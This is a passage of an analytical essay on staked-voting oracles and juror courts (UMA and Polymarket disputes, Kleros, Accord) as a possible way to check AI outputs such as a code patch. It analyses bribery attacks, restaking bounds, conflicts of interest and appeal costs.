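Its documentation proposes a way to hide the verdict from such contracts. Suppose a price of 50 entitles Alice and Bob to $50 each from a pot of $100. Before the vote, Alice's friend Charlie secretly adds $50 for Alice and privately proves to the voters where the money should go. The voters then order payments of $100 to Alice and $50 to Bob. A contract that inferred the price from these payments would get 67. The documentation warns that the proofs are costly and could let someone overload the voting system. The method also can't help when the verdict has to be public, as in a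 prediction market or a published judgement of an AI model.

With AI outputs, much of the profit may come from outside the bets. A good verdict on the billing patch might win its vendor the contract, and might also help the vendor sell to other companies or raise its share price. If asked how much it stands to gain, the vendor has a reason to give a low figure.

A single stake also secures many questions at once. An attacker who has gathered 65% of the votes can use them on every question in the round, so her profit grows with the number of questions while her cost stays the same. A stake of $20 million may be enough to secure one question with $200,000 riding on it, but it is less likely to be enough for a hundred such questions, which together have $20 million riding on them.

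### Matching the stake to the questions

Liu and colleagues propose a system that checks, before each vote, whether there is enough stake for all the questions. For question j, let π_j be an upper bound on what an attacker could gain, and α_j the share of votes that decides the outcome. The stake committed to the question must be at least

r_j = π_j / α_j.

Forcing a wrong verdict then takes stake worth at least α_j · r_j = π_j. If the vendor stands to gain 50,000 and a simple majority decides the verdict, the vote needs 100,000 in total stake, but the vote on the patch described earlier had 1,000.

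The attackers must lose this stake, so the system adds an outside reviewer. The verdict stands and traders get their money, but the winning voters' stake stays locked for a time. Anyone can post a bond to appeal to a trusted authority. If the authority finds the answer wrong, it slashes those who voted for it and uses the money to compensate traders.

There are two ways to count stake when voters back several questions. Under staking, each unit backs only one question. Under restaking, a voter may commit the same unit to several. The system then divides each question's requirement among its voters in proportion to what they committed, so that voter i's load is

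Σ_j r_j · w_ij / W_j,

where w_ij is her commitment to question j and W_j is everybody's. Her total load must not exceed her stake.

In the paper's example, scaled up by a hundred, questions A and B each require 60 and two voters have 100 each.

| Voter | Committed to A | Committed to B | Load under staking | Load under restaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60 | 120 | 82.5 |
| Second | 0 | 100 | 100 | 37.5 |

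Staking rules out this arrangement because the first voter has promised 120 with a stake of only 100. Restaking allows it because the second voter has committed more than enough stake to B and takes over part of the load. Liu and colleagues prove that passing both tests makes every combination of attacks unprofitable. The proof divides the attackers' gains among them in proportion to the stake each used. On question j, a unit of attacking stake can gain at most r_j / W_j. A voter can therefore gain at most her load across all questions, and her load is no larger than what she stands to lose.

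Restaking does not create extra security. If voters can divide their commitments freely, they can secure the same sets of questions with or without restaking, provided the questions' requirements add up to no more than the total stake. With $20 million staked and a 65% threshold, they can secure at most 65 simultaneous questions with $200,000 riding on each. Restaking adds flexibility when voters choose their own commitments and don't coordinate perfectly.

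The system also has to pay people to take part. Liu and colleagues simulated the rewards this requires, using historical stakes and assuming that checking a question costs each voter $0.20, $1 or $4 on average. Total rewards of about $20, $120 and $480, respectively, were enough for 99% of the questions that could be secured. All three are less than the $750 bond that UMA typically requires from a proposer.

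The rewards are low partly because one or a few large voters often have enough stake to secure a question. Relying on so few voters is sensible if any voter who makes the effort to check learns the right answer, as the model assumes. It works poorly when the answer depends on finding a log file that most readers miss. The guarantee also assumes that somebody appeals every corrupt verdict, that the reviewer gets it right, and that π_j covers all the profit. The simulations used open interest for π_j, which leaves out bets elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also exclude ambiguous questions. The design therefore relies on an honest, competent reviewer instead of an honest majority. The reviewer has to step in only occasionally, which may be a good trade when such a reviewer exists.

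### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An attacker may not have to buy tokens or pay any voters if she uses the p+ε attack, which Buterin described in 2015 and credited to Andrew Miller.

Suppose 1,001 voters each have one vote and earn 1 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. The patch has a serious defect. The vendor promises 1.01 to everyone who votes "sound", but only if "serious defect" wins.

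| Her vote | Most others vote "serious defect" | Most others vote "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious defect" | 1 | 0 |
| "Sound" | 1.01 | 1 |

A voter earns more by voting "sound", whatever she expects the others to do. If everybody reasons this way, "sound" wins and the vendor owes nothing. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, also stresses that a successful attack costs the attacker nothing.

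This is worse than the bad equilibria of majority slashing described earlier, in which a voter hid a defect because she expected others to miss or hide it. Here the vendor covers her loss if she ends up in the minority, so she can do better by lying even if she is certain that the others will vote honestly.

The vendor must be able to pay if the plan fails, and can prove it by having a program hold the money in escrow. In the worst case, 500 voters accept the offer but "serious defect" still wins by one vote, and the vendor owes 505. If minority voters also lose their whole deposit of 100 in a close vote, the vendor has to promise each of them a little over 101, which raises the worst case to about 50,500. That is more than the contract is worth, so a vendor who doubts that voters will follow may give up. If they do follow, the vendor gets all of the money back, and the only cost is interest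 for the four days it is locked up, about 55 at 10% a year.

Large deposits therefore increase how much money a briber needs to have, but hardly affect what a successful bribe costs. Buterin thought this might be enough in practice, if nobody with that much money wants to attack.

UMA's penalties are far smaller. At 0.1%, a holder with $10,000 staked loses $10 by voting with the minority. If she voted with a 65% majority, she would gain about $5 from the minority's penalties. A promise of slightly over $15 outweighs the loss and the missed gain together. For 65% of the $20 million stake in the example, the promises would total about $20,000, while buying the tokens would cost $13 million. This ignores any fall in the token's price, which matters to small holders only to the extent that they think their own votes will decide the result.

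### Counter-bribes, coordination and secrecy

The billing company could respond by paying an extra 0.02 for every vote for "serious defect". A voter who expects the truth to win would then earn 1.02 by voting honestly and 1.01 by lying. Honest voting would be an equilibrium again, at a cost to the company of about 20, though everyone voting "sound" would also be an equilibrium. But the vendor can raise its promise to 2, which still costs it nothing if the attack works. The company would then have to add more than 1 per vote and actually pay it, so a bidding war favours the vendor.

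The company might instead copy the vendor's offer and promise 1.01 to each voter who chooses "serious defect" if "sound" wins. Each voter then earns more in the minority than in the majority, whichever side wins. The likely result is a nearly even split, which leaves one of the bidders owing money to about 500 voters. The vendor can no longer expect to win without paying, but the verdict has little to do with the patch, so it isn't useful to the company.

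UMA proposes to counter bribes by raising the reward for honest voting. In its older model, voters who agree with the majority share newly issued tokens worth r for every token in the vote. With half the voters corrupt, each honest token earns 2r, so a bribe above 2r per token succeeds. UMA argues that attackers won't bother, because they know token holders could vote to increase r whenever somebody offers more. This defence works only if holders learn of the bribe in time and pass the change before the disputed vote ends, and the attacker can bribe the same people in both votes. UMA also later changed the reward so that stakers earn newly issued tokens however they vote, which means only the slashing penalties treat right and wrong votes differently.

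Buterin considered letting each round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the previous one. An attacker would then have to corrupt all later rounds too. But if voters expect the attacker to pay in some future round, they have a reason to cooperate in every round before it. For this reason, and because people value distant rewards less, the scheme works about as well as a large deposit, which is simpler.

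Voters could also cooperate against the briber. If 51% vote for the truth and 49% for the lie, the truth wins and the 49% collect the bribe, so the voters do very well as a group. But each member of the 51% would earn more by joining the 49%, and once enough of them switch, the lie wins and nobody collects the bribe. Buterin concluded that no such scheme yet worked, but said someone might find one that does.

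Sealed ballots don't stop this kind of bribe, because the briber pays after the votes are opened. She would struggle if votes stayed secret forever and voters couldn't prove how they had voted. Slashing makes that secrecy hard to maintain, because anyone who can see a voter's balance fall after a verdict can infer how he voted. A court of randomly drawn jurors relies instead on the briber not knowing in advance whom to pay.

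Voters might also refuse the bribe. Buterin noted that Bitcoin mining is open to the same attack. A miner who earns 25 bitcoins for a block on the winning branch would switch to an attacker's branch if promised 25.01 should that branch lose. Bitcoin had survived anyway, and he suggested that enough miners might be altruistic to make attackers unsure of success, and that staked votes might work in practice for the same reason. This is reassuring about small bribes, but it relies on honest voters, an assumption the economic guarantee was supposed to replace.

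### Recent results on bribery and slashing

Most of the formal work on bribery concerns block consensus, where stakeholders agree on the order of transactions. In *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) distinguish two kinds of bribe. If the briber pays whoever follows her instructions, whether or not the attack works, everyone taking the bribe is an equilibrium, but everyone behaving honestly is not. If she pays only when the attack succeeds, both are equilibria. (The p+ε bribe pays only when the attack fails.) They find that slashing offenders or withholding new tokens from them can make honesty an equilibrium again under the first kind of bribe.

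But they also find that a larger fall in the token's price can make an attack cheaper. Suppose a participant gets back her deposit of 100 tokens if she refuses a bribe and loses it if she accepts, and everyone else has accepted. If the attack drives the price from $1 to $0.50, refusing saves her $50. If it drives the price to $0.10, refusing saves her only $10, so the briber can offer less. *The case against slashing?* had criticised a16z crypto's analysis for leaving out the fall in price once slashing was in place. In the model of Karakostas and colleagues, including that fall can weaken the penalty, so the two deterrents don't simply add up. The finding assumes that the system can identify and slash offenders even after a successful attack. A corrupt majority of voters on a patch keeps its deposits, so a briber has even less to compensate them for.

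Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, wrote programs that bribe the validators who maintain Ethereum. A briber deposits money, and the program pays any validator who proves that she did what the briber wanted, so neither side has to trust the other. One program buys votes for a competing version of recent history. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues estimate that bribes of less than 0.09 ether, or about $334, could be enough to split the chain if validators care only about profit, although validators had staked about $115 billion. The bribes are low because Ethereum doesn't slash validators for the requested actions.

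The dollar figures don't apply to voters on AI outputs, but the method would work on those voters because a vote on a blockchain is a signed message that a program can check once it is revealed. A false judgement is no easier to prove than these actions, so the total stake is a similarly poor guide to the cost of an attack.

Chung and Liu-Zhang argue that slashing can fail even when the offence is provable. In their scheme, validators first register their willingness to attack with a public program. Registering isn't an offence, so they can find out whether enough others will join without risking their stake, which the usual argument for slashing assumes they can't do. If too few register, the attack doesn't go ahead. If enough do, they sign two conflicting histories and use their control of the blockchain to keep out any transaction that would slash them until they have withdrawn their stake.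 Joining is then worthwhile for any gain, however large the stakes. The scheme needs more votes than splitting the chain alone would, and the model leaves out any fall in the token's price.

UMA's voters can't block their penalties in this way, because the penalties run on Ethereum, which other people maintain. But holders who want a false verdict don't need to block them. They can use the same kind of registration to learn whether they have 65% of the stake, and if they do, the rules don't call for slashing them.

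## What the disputes on Polymarket show

Polymarket provides a large public record of decisions by staked voters. Its own staff settled disputed bets in its early years, but holders of UMA's tokens have settled them since early 2022. These voters judge news events rather than AI outputs, but they post stakes, vote under majority slashing and decide who receives large sums.

### From a $750 bond to a token vote

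When someone creates a market, a program called an adapter stores its rules and sends UMA a request for the answer. The request can go unanswered for days or weeks until the event happens. Once the outcome seems clear, a proposer submits an answer with a bond, typically $750. The answer can be yes, no, a 50–50 split or "too early", which pays nobody and keeps the market open. A challenger must post a bond of the same size. If the challenge period passes without a dispute, the answer stands.

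After a first dispute, the adapter drops the disputed request and sends a new one, so that somebody can propose another answer. A token vote decides the market only if someone disputes the second answer too. Holders vote by commit-reveal over about two days, and an answer needs the support of 65% of all staked tokens. If no answer reaches that share, UMA repeats the vote in the next round. Voters in the minority lose a small part of their stake (0.1% at launch).

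Nechepurenko (2026) found in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* that the median wait for a new proposal after a first dispute was 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the version of the adapter. The median time from a second dispute to settlement was 2.8 to 3.7 days.

Polymarket keeps some control over the result. It can publish clarifications of a market's rules, and the adapter lets administrators reset a market or settle it manually. Polymarket has overruled UMA on rare occasions, according to a May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Mint.

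### How often people dispute an answer

Nechepurenko used the event logs of Polygon, the blockchain on which Polymarket settles its bets, up to the end of November 2025. He tracked each request separately, because one market can have several, and linked requests to markets only by exact identifiers. He counted 185,550 questions, 184,148 requests, 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes. About one dispute in six (253) concerned a request that had replaced an earlier one. Most first disputes therefore ended when somebody proposed a new answer and nobody objected.

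*Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger dataset that runs to September 2026. Its dispute rate is a fifth of Nechepurenko's, and other published rates use different denominators.

| Source | Count | Denominator | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nechepurenko | 1,604 disputes | 159,447 proposals | To November 2025 | 1.0% |
| Jia and colleagues | 4,334 disputes | 2,123,464 proposals | To September 2026 | 0.2% |
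| Jia and colleagues | 2,358 disputed markets | Markets settled through UMA | 2026 | Under 1% |
| Polymarket, in Mint | Contracts that trigger a UMA vote | All contracts | May 2026 | 0.2% |

The number of disputes rose while the rate fell. By May 2026, more than 1,150 bets had triggered disputes that year, more than in all of 2025. If the two datasets are comparable, there were about 2,700 disputes and nearly two million new proposals after November 2025, a rate of 0.14%.

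A platform that adds many easy questions will see its dispute rate fall, even if people dispute the hard ones as often as before. This probably explains part of the fall on Polymarket. Jia and colleagues count 357,359 sports markets and 243,242 cryptocurrency markets, compared with 46,883 in politics, and most of the cryptocurrency markets are about whether a price will reach some level or range. The overall dispute rate of 0.2% is therefore a poor guide to how often people would dispute a question that needs judgement.

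### What the votes were about

Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 records of UMA votes from before June 2026 by their final decision:

- "Too early": 1,792 (54%)
- Yes: 823 (25%)
- No: 640 (19%)
- Unknown, which pays both sides half: 68 (2%)

So in more than half of these votes, the voters decided that someone had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one. Voters can usually check this using the rules, the date and the news. It is close to the kind of public fact for which Buterin's focal-point argument works best, and Liu and colleagues treat these cases as routine corrections.

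Many questions may have been ambiguous even though few verdicts were "unknown", because a voter who thinks a question has no clear answer and votes "unknown" loses stake if most of the others pick a side. Several of the best-known disputes ended in a yes or no although they depended on the meaning of one word.

We also can't tell from the records how often the voters were wrong, because the classification uses only UMA's own decisions and doesn't check them against independently established answers.

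### Voters with bets of their own

UMA doesn't stop token holders from voting on bets in which they have money. The Journal compared blockchain data with Polymarket accounts over the previous year and linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to an account. At least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome of nearly one in five disputes, the 300-odd mentioned earlier. These are minimum figures, since a voter can trade from an account that nobody has linked to her. They don't show how large the positions were, whether the holders voted in their own favour, or whether their votes changed any result.

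Voters can even take a position after they learn that a dispute has begun. Jia and colleagues found 2,347 markets in which people traded in the 24 hours after the event that put the outcome in doubt, normally the first dispute. Trading resumed a median of one hour after that event and peaked around the seventh hour.

In most disputes, the ten largest wallets also cast more than half of the votes. Ten wallets with half the stake can stop anyone else from reaching 65%, though they can't reach it by themselves.

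Some holders pool their tokens and let a committee vote for them. One pool, UMA.rocks, cast 8% of the votes in recent disputes. In April 2026 it dismissed a committee member known as Scout over allegations of earlier market manipulation. He denied manipulating markets, but told the Journal that he routinely bet on disputed markets while taking part in the votes on them.

A pool like this weakens the link between influence and risk. In the earlier example, a holder with $10,000 staked was about $15 worse off if she voted with the minority. If she also holds a bet that pays $2,000 if the false answer wins, voting for that answer is profitable once her vote raises its chance of winning by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A holder with $10,000 out of $20 million rarely has that much influence. A committee member who helps direct 8% of the votes might, and everyone in the pool shares the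 penalty for a bad vote.

Scout's defence was that voters without a bet spent "five minutes max" on a dispute, while he had a reason to research it properly. He told the Journal that the only alternative to voters like him was "morons with no conflict of interest". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a bet does give a voter a reason to find out which answer is right. It also gives her a reason to vote for the wrong answer if she bet on it.

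James Fry, a spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, said the foundation had never seen credible evidence of manipulation. He attributed the complaints to "a small number of traders who lost money on their bets". Losing traders do have a motive to complain, but Fry's answer isn't strong evidence that the voters were honest, because a corrupt vote can look exactly like a sincere one.

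A record of siding with the majority doesn't distinguish honest voters from those who swing the result or guess how others will vote. Suppose 100 disputes come to a vote, and a large holder swings three of them the wrong way. An honest voter who always finds the right answer agrees with the majority 97 times. The large holder agrees with it 100 times, and so does someone who reads nothing but correctly guesses how the others will vote. Some traders use the votes of the UMA.rocks pool to predict UMA's verdicts. The pool could have earned that reputation because it is usually right, because other voters follow it or because it has enough votes to affect the result.

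### A quarter of the votes

Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April 2025. CoinDesk (2025) put the bet at $7 million and reported that the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two sides had not officially agreed to anything. Somebody had proposed "yes" as the outcome, and the token holders upheld it after a challenge. According to cryptonewz (2025), Polymarket said the market had resolved too soon, but it stood by the vote and refused refunds.

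Suspicion fell on one large holder. A second report on cryptonewz identified the account BornTooLate.eth, one of the five largest stakers with about 1.3 million UMA tokens, which voted "yes". ForkLog (2025) relayed a claim, attributed to a team statement on Discord, that a single holder had cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts.

Accounts differ on whether that 25% refers to votes cast or to all UMA tokens. It almost certainly means votes cast, because five million is a quarter of 20 million, which is close to the number of tokens staked, while UMA's total supply is several times larger. An undated UMA proposal on Goverland, a site for governance votes, gives UMA's reward rate at the time as 0.18 tokens a second, or 26.3% of the stake a year. That implies about 21.6 million staked tokens, of which 5 million would be 23%. This is an inference from staking figures,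 and only a tally of the ballots could confirm the 5 million.

A quarter of the votes is not enough to win, whether the threshold is 50% or 65%, so other holders must have voted "yes" as well. They may have been allies, read the rules differently, or expected "yes" to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. UMA's supporters denied that there had been an attack and said the oracle had worked as intended. The motive is also unclear. ForkLog reported that the holder profited, but according to a headline on CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* page, nobody appeared to have made much money.

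This case is worrying because the question was fairly easy. Anyone could read in the news that there was no signed agreement, and voters could have chosen "too early". If a quarter of the votes can help to carry a false answer when the truth is that easy to see, the same share should have more effect when most voters would have to search for the truth.

### Suits and sale dates

In one Polymarket market, people bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. In June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which some news organisations called a suit. The voters settled on "no". According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), the market was worth $237 million.

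People disagreed about what counts as a suit, which the market's rules didn't define. Everyone could see the photographs, so better research would not have settled the dispute. Other disputes have also been about what a word means. The Journal describes one about whether a livestreamer had made a "credible" announcement that he and his partner were expecting a baby. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports another about whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities.

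In the bitcoin market, the event and its date were clear. Traders bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Challengers disputed two proposals of "no", and the question went to a vote.

Polymarket then posted a bulletin saying that nobody had confirmed a sale within the market's timeframe and that later confirmation did not count. Such a rule is defensible, since a market with a deadline also needs a deadline for evidence. But the question was about when Strategy sold, not when it disclosed the sale, and two sister markets with later deadlines had already settled as "yes" without a dispute. Nobody doubted the sale, but "yes" traded at about 12 cents on the dollar while the May market was waiting for the vote, because traders were pricing the likely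 verdict.

The vote was 98.6% for "no". We should expect such a lopsided result under majority slashing once the platform has announced its reading, even if the answer wasn't obvious. A voter who thought the bulletin was wrong would still expect the others to follow it, and would lose stake by dissenting. Some voters surely agreed with the bulletin, but we can't distinguish them in the tally from those who merely predicted its effect. Some traders later sued Polymarket over the ruling.

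Liu and colleagues cite both the suit and the bitcoin sale as examples of the ambiguous questions that their own design leaves out. UMA's penalty applies to these questions too, so people can lose money for a reasonable reading.

Polymarket itself has rejected a nearly unanimous vote. In a dispute over whether Trump's son Barron had been involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT, nearly all the token holders voted that he probably had not. Polymarket said UMA was wrong and called the evidence of his involvement "conclusive". Because it rejected this verdict but let the Ukraine one stand, traders in a disputed market have to predict Polymarket's judgement as well as the voters'.

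Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from market creators, affecting 1,350 questions, which is not far short of the number of disputes. Matching them to requests gives 1,711 pairs, because one clarification can apply to several requests. In 83% of the pairs, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an answer, when it could prevent a dispute. In about 9%, it came after a reset and before settlement. A clarification that late can still help voters, but traders already hold positions on both readings, so the market creator is effectively choosing between them.

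### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since August 2025, some Polymarket markets have used a version of UMA's oracle that can restrict proposals to whitelisted proposers. UMA's documentation describes a default whitelist with eligibility criteria, but Polymarket's user pages still say anyone can propose. Nechepurenko could not determine which of the 61,595 requests on this version were subject to the whitelist.

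Challengers disputed 0.26% of proposals on the new version, compared with 2.6% on an older one. This is consistent with experienced proposers making fewer premature proposals. But the two versions handled different questions at different times, so the whitelist may not explain the whole difference.

A few addresses now make most of the proposals. In November 2025, one address made 45% of the proposals on the new version, and the top five made 71%. Among settled requests that month, 99.9% of first proposals matched the final answer. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a false proposal that nobody disputes becomes the final answer and counts as a match.

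UMA also raised the share of staked tokens that must agree from 50% to 65%. Its proposal calculated that the change would have affected only 6 of the 291 requests in its 2025 voting data, or 2%. The higher threshold makes it harder for a large holder to decide a close vote, but it makes no difference when nearly everyone votes the same way, as in the bitcoin market.

The proposal on Goverland would cut the rewards for staking from 26.3% to 22.6% a year, with further cuts to follow. UMA would reverse the first cut if the number of people who reveal their votes fell by more than 20%. This safeguard protects turnout, but it wouldn't detect voters taking less care.

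None of these measures bars people from voting on their own bets. In March 2026 Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the dispute process "messy" and promised improvements soon but gave no details. By September, Jia and colleagues were recording results from newer Polymarket modules as well as from UMA, although many of the newer modules' records appear to come from moving existing markets to the new system.

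Some competitors don't use token votes. Kalshi, another prediction market, decides disputes itself. In May 2026, the trading platform Hyperliquid launched markets that its validators settle with automated news software, using a source named in advance.

### From news events to AI outputs

Polymarket gets much of its checking for free, because a false proposal immediately threatens everyone who bet on the other answer. Some of them have thousands of dollars at stake, so they hardly need a challenger's reward to read the proposal. With the billing patch, unless people also bet on the verdict, only the company and perhaps a rival vendor would lose from a false "no serious defect", and the company posted the question to avoid having to read the code. A low rate of undetected errors on Polymarket, if it has one, would therefore not carry over to cases like the billing patch.

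Mistakes are also easier to notice on Polymarket. Traders could object to the Ukraine verdict because news reports contradicted it. If voters wrongly clear a patch with an open log file, no public evidence contradicts them until someone exploits the leak. A system for judging AI outputs could therefore have fewer scandals than Polymarket just because fewer people would recognise its mistakes.

The cases would also be harder on average. More than half of UMA's votes ended in "too early", and that question rarely comes up for a reviewer who already has the whole patch. A voter may be able to check a date in five minutes but can rarely find a subtle defect in unfamiliar code in that time. Judging a patch therefore takes more competence than UMA's voters have had to show.

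Staked judgements of AI outputs would have almost the same problem with wording. "Serious" and "outsiders" in the company's question are as open to argument as "suit" and "permanent". If the company clarifies after a dispute that a contractor counts as an outsider, voters will probably accept that definition, as they accepted the clarification in the bitcoin market. The company should therefore settle such definitions before anyone posts a bond. Otherwise, whoever writes the clarification largely decides the case, and in a dispute over an AI product that may well be the buyer or the vendor.

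Voters judging AI outputs would also have conflicts of interest, and these would be harder to find. The Journal could connect Polymarket voters to their bets because a public blockchain records both, but it doesn't record whether a voter works for the AI vendor or owns its shares. The people best able to judge a model's code often work for the company that built the model or for a competitor, so excluding everyone with an interest could also exclude many of the voters most likely to spot the log file.

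## Drawn juries and appeals

Anyone who holds UMA's tokens can vote on a Polymarket dispute, including people who have bet on the outcome, and few voters earn enough from one vote to spend an afternoon on it. A court of randomly drawn jurors instead picks a few people for each dispute, with a probability proportional to their stake, and pays them to read the evidence. Someone with 1% of the stake gets a seat on a panel of three about 3% of the time, so she can't bet on a disputed question and count on judging it. The loser can appeal to a larger panel, and the last ruling determines which jurors on every panel earn money and which lose it.

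### How Kleros and Accord pay jurors

*Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) describes the original design, which runs on Ethereum. Candidate jurors stake a token called PNK in a court that suits their skills. When a dispute arrives, a program draws staked tokens at random, and each drawn token gives its owner one vote. A limit of one vote per account would reward large holders for splitting their tokens among many accounts. The jurors then have a few days to read the evidence and the court's written policy and commit to a vote.

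A juror who votes against the final ruling loses

D = α × minimum stake × her number of votes,

where α is a fraction that each court chooses. The jurors on her panel who voted for the final ruling divide these losses and the arbitration fees among themselves. Without such penalties, as *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* points out, a juror's best strategy would be to flip a coin and collect the fee.

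Accord, which Schuh published in October 2026 for the Solana blockchain, keeps this payment rule but gives each account at most one seat on a panel. In Schuh's example, a program holds 2,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, while a client and a developer dispute whether the developer delivered the work. Filing the dispute costs 20 USDC, of which 15 goes to three jurors and 5 goes towards rewarding a successful appeal. Each juror has staked at least 1,000 units and can lose 20% of that minimum, or 200. Schuh leaves the currency of the stake open, so the calculations here use USDC.

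Two jurors vote to refund the client and one votes to pay the developer. If nobody appeals within 72 hours, the client gets her 2,000 back. The two jurors in the majority each earn 7 in fees and 100 from the third juror's penalty.

Lesaege and colleagues work out whether reading the evidence pays. Let p be the chance that a careful reader picks the winning side, e the cost of reading, f the fee per juror and M the size of the panel. If the other jurors also read carefully and err independently, a careful juror earns on average

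(f + D)(1 − (1 − p)^M) − D − e.

With Accord's figures and p = 0.8, this comes to 3.36 − e. If reading a patch costs 5, as in the earlier examples, a careful juror loses money, and the fee has to rise from 5 to about 6.65 for her to break even. A juror who flips a coin loses about 73 per case.

However, if a juror can pick the winning side more often by guessing than careful jurors do by reading, the guesser will earn more, whatever the fee and the deposit. If nine in ten disputed patches were sound, a juror who always voted "sound" would earn about 29 per case. This is the rare-defect problem again, but it should be less severe in a court that hears only disputes. Far more than one in ten of these patches should be defective, because somebody has paid to dispute each one.

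### What a larger panel changes

The jury formula introduced earlier gives the chance that most jurors on a panel are right if each is independently right with probability p. Schuh turns it into a capture formula by replacing p with q, an attacker's share of the stake, which gives the chance that the attacker holds most of the seats. Accord's panels grow from 3 jurors to 7, 15 and finally 31. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* explains that doubling the panel and adding one each time ensures that the new jurors always outnumber the old ones.

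| Accuracy (p) or stake share (q) | 3 seats | 7 seats | 15 seats | 31 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 7% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 57% | 61% | 65% | 71% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 79% | 87% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

An attacker with a quarter of the stake, like the holder accused of swaying the Ukraine vote, can't win an open vote alone. But if she spreads her stake over several accounts, she has a 16% chance of being drawn for a majority of the seats on a panel of three, and she could expect to control about that share of disputes if nobody appealed. On a panel of 31, her chance falls to about one in 800.

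If an attacker holds more than half of the stake, each appeal makes her more likely to win. Kleros relies on a fork as its last defence against this. Accord has no such defence, but each of its jury pools can use a different currency for stakes, so buying control of one pool doesn't give her control of the others. In either system, a small court of specialists is cheaper to take over than a large one, because an attacker only needs to stake more than all the other jurors in that court combined.

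The table also assumes that jurors on larger panels are as accurate as those on smaller ones, which may not be true. Kleros counts more than 760 active jurors in 23 courts, an average of only about 33 per court if nobody stakes in more than one. A few appeals would use up most of the specialists in a court that small. Kleros therefore moves a case to a broader parent court once the panel reaches a certain size, and eventually to the General Court, where jurors need no particular skill.

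This makes bribery harder but can make the ruling worse. Three programmers who are each right 80% of the time reach the right verdict on 90% of patches, while 31 generalists who are each right 55% of the time do so on 71%. Kleros's written policy is that jurors in the General Court should uphold the lower court's ruling if they lack the skills to judge a case and see no evidence of an attack. This is sensible, but it means an appeal to the General Court will rarely correct an honest mistake about a subtle defect.

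### The price of a wrong ruling

Nobody can bribe a panel before the draw, because nobody knows who will be on it. After the draw, the jurors' accounts are public and the developer can approach them.

Schuh estimates that a juror needs at least her lost fee plus her penalty, or 5 + 200 = 205 in the example. To hold a ruling through every appeal, the developer has to buy a majority of each panel, which costs at least

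((J + 1)(2^(m + 1) − 1)/2) × (f + λ),

where J is the size of the first panel, m the number of appeals and λ the penalty. With three jurors and three appeals, he has to buy 30 seats for 6,150.

| Panel | Seats to buy | Bribes for this panel | Total bribes | Payment required to appeal to this panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 410 | 410 | – |
| 7 | 4 | 820 | 1,230 | 75 |
| 15 | 8 | 1,640 | 2,870 | 155 |
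| 31 | 16 | 3,280 | 6,150 | 315 |

The dispute is worth 2,000 to the developer. If the client accepts the first ruling, he spends 410 on bribes to gain 2,000, but if she appeals at least twice, bribery loses him money. Once he has spent 1,230 bribing the first two panels, he may still spend another 1,640 on the third if he thinks the client will then give up, because winning is worth more than that further bribe.

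The 410 bribe may also be too high. It compensates the jurors for losing, but if nobody appeals, their votes become the final ruling, and they keep their stakes and share the honest juror's 200. If both were sure of this, they would need hardly any bribe. But a juror who expects a successful appeal also gives up her share of other jurors' penalties, so she might want about 307.

Each juror would normally worry that the other will take the money but vote honestly. But a juror can prove her sealed vote by disclosing it with the random number used to seal it, so the developer can pay only on proof and can show each juror that he has bought the other. Lesaege and colleagues plan to let jurors replace their sealed votes until the deadline, so that an early proof might be out of date. They concede that jurors could still prove their votes after the deadline. A briber who puts the money in escrow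 can wait until then.

An attacker who can't win may try to prevent a ruling. Accord needs two thirds of a panel to open their votes. If two of three jurors don't open theirs, they lose 200 each and the program draws a new panel. After three failed draws, the dispute ends without a ruling. Blocking a ruling this way costs 1,200 in penalties, and the attacker would have to control two seats on every panel.

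### Who will appeal

Schuh recognises that nothing forces a losing party to appeal, and that the attacker can pay her not to. Under Accord's rules, the client pays 75 for the first appeal. If she wins, she gets back a bond of 35 and receives a bounty of 10, so even a successful appeal costs her 30. An unsuccessful one costs 40. If she thinks she has a 60% chance of recovering her 2,000, appealing is worth about 1,170 to her. The developer could offer her 1,200, pay the two jurors 410 and still gain 390. He can't profitably do this if she puts her chances above roughly 80%.

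With the billing patch, buying off the loser would be much cheaper. Suppose a bribed jury clears the patch. The challenger loses her bond of 100 and misses a reward of 50, so she has only 150 to gain from an appeal. The vendor has a contract worth 50,000 and can easily pay her that much not to appeal. The company has far more to lose from a data leak, but it would appeal only if it knew the ruling was wrong and was willing to pay for the appeal itself.

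The honest juror whom the two bribed jurors outvoted also has a strong reason to appeal. Accord lets anyone appeal. If the ruling stands, she loses 200. If a later panel overturns it, she receives all of her panel's fees and the other two jurors' penalties, a total of 415. An appeal is worthwhile for her if it has more than about a 6% chance of success. The developer would have to pay her not to appeal, which could cost nearly 400. This makes bribery riskier than the side payment alone suggests. But it doesn't help when all three jurors have honestly missed the log file, because then no juror gains by appealing.

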